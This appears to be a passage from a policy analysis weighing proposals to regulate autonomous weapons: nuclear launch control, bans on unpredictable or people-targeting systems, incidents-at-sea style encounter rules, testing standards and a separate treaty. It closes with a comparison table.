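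A government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders might want automatic nuclear retaliation to deter one. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automatic system, called Perimeter, for this purpose. Such a system could also make a crisis safer, because leaders who are sure of retaliation have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Other states would struggle to detect it, since it consists mostly of software and communications links. They would have a better chance of spotting a nuclear bomber without a cockpit. But an agreement to limit such systems would need only the few states with nuclear weapons to join.

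In November 2026 the United States and China seem to have extended the principle beyond nuclear weapons. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). China's state news agency gave a vaguer account, reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

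Bessent said this limit had nothing to do with competition, though he also insisted that America must stay ahead in AI. He is probably right that neither government wants software to launch a major operation. But a limit on major operations would not cover most of the encounters that could lead to one, such as the one at the reef, where the boats were on a routine patrol.

### A ban on unpredictable weapons

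The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose users can't adequately foresee or control their effects. Laurent Gisel, the head of its arms unit, wants rules in place before armed forces deploy such weapons in large numbers, according to Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

In peacetime, a state gains little by secretly keeping a weapon that its own commanders distrust. But it is hard to decide how predictable a weapon must be to escape a ban. Gisel considers the risks relatively limited for ships' guns that shoot down missiles. He is more worried about radar-hunting munitions like the Harpy, because the radar may stand on infrastructure that civilians also use. Banning the Harpy would take away a weapon that armies already own and value, but a ban that exempts it may cover very little that any army has bought.

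Other states can see a weapon's accidents but not how predictable it is, and one accident doesn't show whether it fails once in 10 missions or once in 10,000. Negotiators could instead limit things that investigators can measure after an incident, such as how long a weapon may search and over what area. A munition that searches an empty stretch of desert for 20 minutes can surprise its owner in fewer ways than one that searches a province for six hours.

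The major powers would have to join if the aim is to prevent a war between them, and many other states if the aim is to protect civilians. The deletions of September 2026 are a bad sign for both aims. Human Rights Watch reports that the experts' text also lost its references to explainability, traceability, design and development. A rule that doesn't cover design may affect a weapon only when a commander is about to use it. By then the state has paid for the weapon and will be reluctant to leave it in storage.

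### A ban on weapons that target people

One proposed rule would let autonomous weapons attack a tank or a radar but not search for human beings. The Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots both ask for this rule, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Soldiers inside a tank could still die in an autonomous attack, so the rule would mainly protect people on foot.

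Gisel objects that these weapons reduce people to data. His practical objection is that a soldier may surrender, or be too badly wounded to fight, after someone activates the weapon but before it fires. The law then protects the soldier, but the weapon may not recognise the change.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would draw a clearer line than a limit on unpredictability, because designers have to give a weapon some description of its targets, and they can check whether it includes people. But states would be much more tempted to cheat, because being able to hunt infantry despite jamming could decide battles. An army could also hide this capability inside a safety feature, since a drone that recognises people in order to spare them could use the same software to attack them. A strike might not reveal the violation, because the wounds would look the same whether a person or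 the weapon chose the target.

States have already banned antipersonnel mines, which Gisel counts as autonomous weapons because they go off when a person comes near, without anyone choosing that person. That ban has mostly held, but mines are separate objects that an army can count and destroy, while software that targets people can sit unused in a drone that the rules allow.

### Procedures for encounters at sea and in the air

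American and Soviet ships and aircraft used to harass each other at sea with threatening passes, and ships sometimes bumped. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States proposed talks in March 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in 1972. The talks took only two sessions of nine days each. William Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this speed to naval staffs, who discussed practical matters away from political attention.

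The agreement restricted how ships behaved, not how many either navy could have. Captains had to take steps to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and avoid manoeuvring in busy waters. Ships watching the other fleet had to keep a safe distance. The two sides also set up ways to tell each other about submarines and ship movements, and consulted regularly, so a navy could complain about a reckless captain without involving its president. Moscow made similar bilateral agreements with a total of 12 NATO members, including the United States, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

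Captains have their own reasons to follow many navigation rules. When two ships are heading straight for each other, the rule is that both turn right. A captain who turns left instead causes a collision that damages his own ship. Horowitz and Scharre call a rule self-enforcing when breaking it is against a state's own interests. One of their examples is the rule that armies must accept surrender. An army that kills prisoners gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death.

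Rules against harassment are weaker. Taking crews off boats makes accidents less serious, which makes harassment more tempting. Suppose a navy gains 2 points by driving a rival's boat out of disputed waters with a close pass, and would lose 10 points in a collision. If the chance of a collision is 30%, the navy loses a net 1 point on average by making the pass, so it keeps its distance. If neither boat has a crew, the navy might lose only 5 points in a collision, and it then gains a net half a point on average by making the pass.

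Gaps in the rules for uncrewed craft may already be contributing to incidents. On 14 March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of an American uncrewed aircraft over the Black Sea, then struck it, and the aircraft was lost. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* says the pilot would have violated the 1972 U.S.-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew. China and Iran have also seized uncrewed American craft, both claiming to protect navigation. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that both craft were returned, though the one Iran took in 2022 was missing sensitive camera equipment. The institute partly attributes the seizures to international collision rules that fit uncrewed vessels badly.

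Horowitz and Scharre suggest an "international autonomous incidents agreement" to fill these gaps. It could set rules for how armed machines approach each other and include a hotline. Each state might also declare that its machines will fire only if someone fires at them first. At the reef, the shooting started because one boat treated jamming as an attack. If the two navies had agreed that jamming alone never justifies firing, and that a boat that loses its link must withdraw, the drifting net would probably have caused at worst a near miss.

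A rival can check rules about how autonomous boats behave, such as keeping their distance, by watching the boats rather than inspecting their software. But it may not know whether a violation was deliberate. Lights or radio signals could show when a boat is operating autonomously, but states would need a reason to signal honestly, and even trained operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated systems. States could also agree to keep autonomous weapons out of certain areas. This would help most in disputed territory, but agreement is also hardest there because a government may fear that withdrawing its patrols would weaken its claim.

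Existing agreements have had mixed results. The United States and China signed agreements on military encounters in 1998 and 2014, but dangerous incidents continued. Chinese and Indian soldiers fought on their disputed border in 2020 despite several agreements meant to prevent it. Still, both sides generally followed a rule against using firearms, which Horowitz and Scharre think probably reduced deaths. Such agreements will not stop a government that wants a confrontation, and a government planning a surprise attack would ignore a rule against firing first.

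Of the proposals, encounter procedures still come closest to rules that each side wants to follow. Breaking Defense reports that experts in the wargame by CNAS and the Hoover Institution recommended them even if China refused to join, or joined and cheated. A navy that makes its boats easier to avoid gains some safety whatever its rival does, but one that gives up a useful weapon may lose a battle if its rival secretly keeps its own.

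An agreement also needs only two parties, and CNAS (2024) expects that others may follow if two prominent states go first. There has been some interest in China, where Senior Colonel Zhou Bo proposed confidence-building measures on military AI in 2020, citing the 1972 agreement as an example. Navies could borrow from commercial shipping. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization adopted a voluntary safety code for autonomous merchant ships (Schuler, *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships*, 2026).

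### Shared testing standards and notification

Horowitz and Scharre also list confidence-building measures that would make weapons safer or less surprising. Governments could publish how they test military AI, agree on common standards and share civilian research on AI safety. They could also notify each other before sending autonomous boats or aircraft into a disputed area, and let officers ask privately how those machines will behave.

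Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal arms control and see measures like these as an alternative. Nuclear inspectors can measure something physical, such as the neutrons from a warhead, and other experts can repeat the measurement. AI researchers have no comparable test that would show in advance whether a system will cause harm.

A state has little reason to break a promise to publish its procedures, but much more reason to skip the tests when war looks close, and outsiders probably wouldn't know. A promise to announce boats is easier to check, because a rival may well see the unannounced ones.

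Good testing advice can also help an enemy. Suppose accidents involving a rival's drones do a state an average of 2 points of harm a year. Sharing its testing methods would prevent 1 point of that harm but add 1.5 points by making the drones more effective in a war, so the state would do better to keep the methods to itself. Horowitz and Scharre recognise this problem and suggest that governments describe their procedures without giving technical details. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons, encouraging other countries to adopt the practice without publishing its own reviews.

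Any state can adopt high standards for military AI on its own, though the benefit is greater if its rivals do the same. But a state that announces such standards and then visibly ignores them may discredit both the standards and itself.

### A treaty outside the CCW

Willing states could write their own treaty and adopt it by majority vote, as campaigners have urged. According to Human Rights Watch, 70 of the CCW's 128 members supported moving to negotiations by September 2026, enough to win a majority vote. States have bypassed the CCW before, most recently to ban cluster munitions in 2008, Antena 3 notes.

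A separate treaty could include both bans the Red Cross wants and restore the rules on design and development that the experts dropped. It could also cover policing. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports that the General Assembly meeting in May 2025 considered machines that kill in policing as well as in war, whereas the experts' final text refers only to the laws of war.

As with any partial treaty, members that faced a hostile non-member would be the most tempted to cheat, and without inspections the others would have trouble detecting it. The treaty could not restrain producers that stayed out, so enough buyers and neighbouring states would have to join for it to make a difference.

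A second negotiation may also weaken the first. Horowitz and Scharre point to cyberspace, where governments set up several competing processes for writing rules and none achieved much. If treaty supporters send their best diplomats to a new forum, they may have less influence over the instrument the experts are now writing in Geneva.

### Can a ban work without full verification?

Treaty supporters reply that a ban can change what states do even if nobody can check every weapon, for example by stigmatising the weapon. Anyone who uses a weapon that is illegal in all circumstances has plainly broken the rule, whereas a rule with exceptions lets the user argue about each case. Lamberth and Scharre agree that simple bans help to stigmatise a weapon, and add that one ban can lead to another. The campaign against landmines probably made the ban on cluster munitions possible, and neither treaty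 requires formal inspections.

A ban may also influence military planning. An army that doesn't expect to have a weapon will buy something else and train its soldiers to fight without it. Breaking the ban later then takes time, because the army has no stocks of the weapon or units trained to use it. This is one reason campaigners want to act soon. In the campaigners' statement published by Human Rights Watch, Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International called for new law before these weapons "become entrenched in military practice".

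A treaty could also put pressure on suppliers. If its members made it a crime to build or sell a banned weapon, companies would have to tell their lawyers, engineers and banks what a product was for, and any of them might report a violation. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a supplier can refuse even without a treaty, but also that a government can pressure it. A company in a country outside the treaty would have no legal duty to refuse.

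These arguments worked better for mines and gas than they are likely to for drones. A gas victim's injuries show which weapon killed him, but an autonomous drone may leave no such evidence, so people may not know there is a violation to condemn. The need to plan ahead would also be a weaker barrier, because an army with thousands of piloted drones already has the stocks and trained units it needs and might only have to change the software. Stigma seems most likely to matter for weapons that target people, which many voters and soldiers find repugnant, and least likely for missiles that target radars.

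### Are existing law and national testing enough?

Opponents of a new treaty, such as Russia, the United States and Israel, rely on the existing laws of war. These laws require an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever the weapon. National testing shows what each weapon can do, and engineers with access to its design can judge this better than diplomats.

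The failure of early rules on gas and submarines gives this view some support, because governments wrote them without knowing how the weapons would develop. AI is changing faster than those technologies did, and Fujimoto and Benz warn that it may have changed further by the time negotiators finish. A vague treaty that asked only for "appropriate" control would add little to existing law.

But general rules leave important questions open, including how well a commander must be able to predict a weapon's behavior before launching it. A country can't settle that question for others by testing its own weapons. The government that wants the weapon also sets the standard, and it can lower that standard on its own. It usually keeps the results secret, so even excellent testing does little to reassure a rival.

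Existing law also does little about the danger that most concerns rivals, which is that a clash between their machines could start a war. The rules that protect civilians don't prevent two uncrewed warships from sinking each other in disputed waters. Each state can test its own ships, but testing can't replace some agreement between them on how the ships will behave when they meet.

### The six proposals compared

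The entries below are judgements based on the arguments above. Governments that face different threats could reasonably disagree with several of them.

| Proposal | Does a state gain by breaking it alone? | Would others notice? | How many states must join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear launch | Little, unless it fears a surprise attack on its leaders | Probably not, except for uncrewed bombers or submarines | The few nuclear states |
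| Ban on unpredictable weapons | Little in peacetime, more if it is losing a war | Mostly after accidents | The major powers to prevent war between them, many more to protect civilians |
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | A lot, if it fights infantry under jamming | Rarely | Most states that make or buy armed drones |
| Encounter procedures | Nothing from causing collisions, something from harassment or a surprise attack | Usually, though not whether it was deliberate | Two, and one can start alone |
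| Testing standards and notification | Little from hiding procedures, more from skipping tests before a war | Often for notification, rarely for testing | One can start, but rivals must follow for the full benefit |
| Treaty outside the CCW | Little if its neighbours are friendly, a lot if a hostile neighbour stays out | Rarely without inspections | Enough buyers and neighbours to matter, and it cannot bind producers that refuse |
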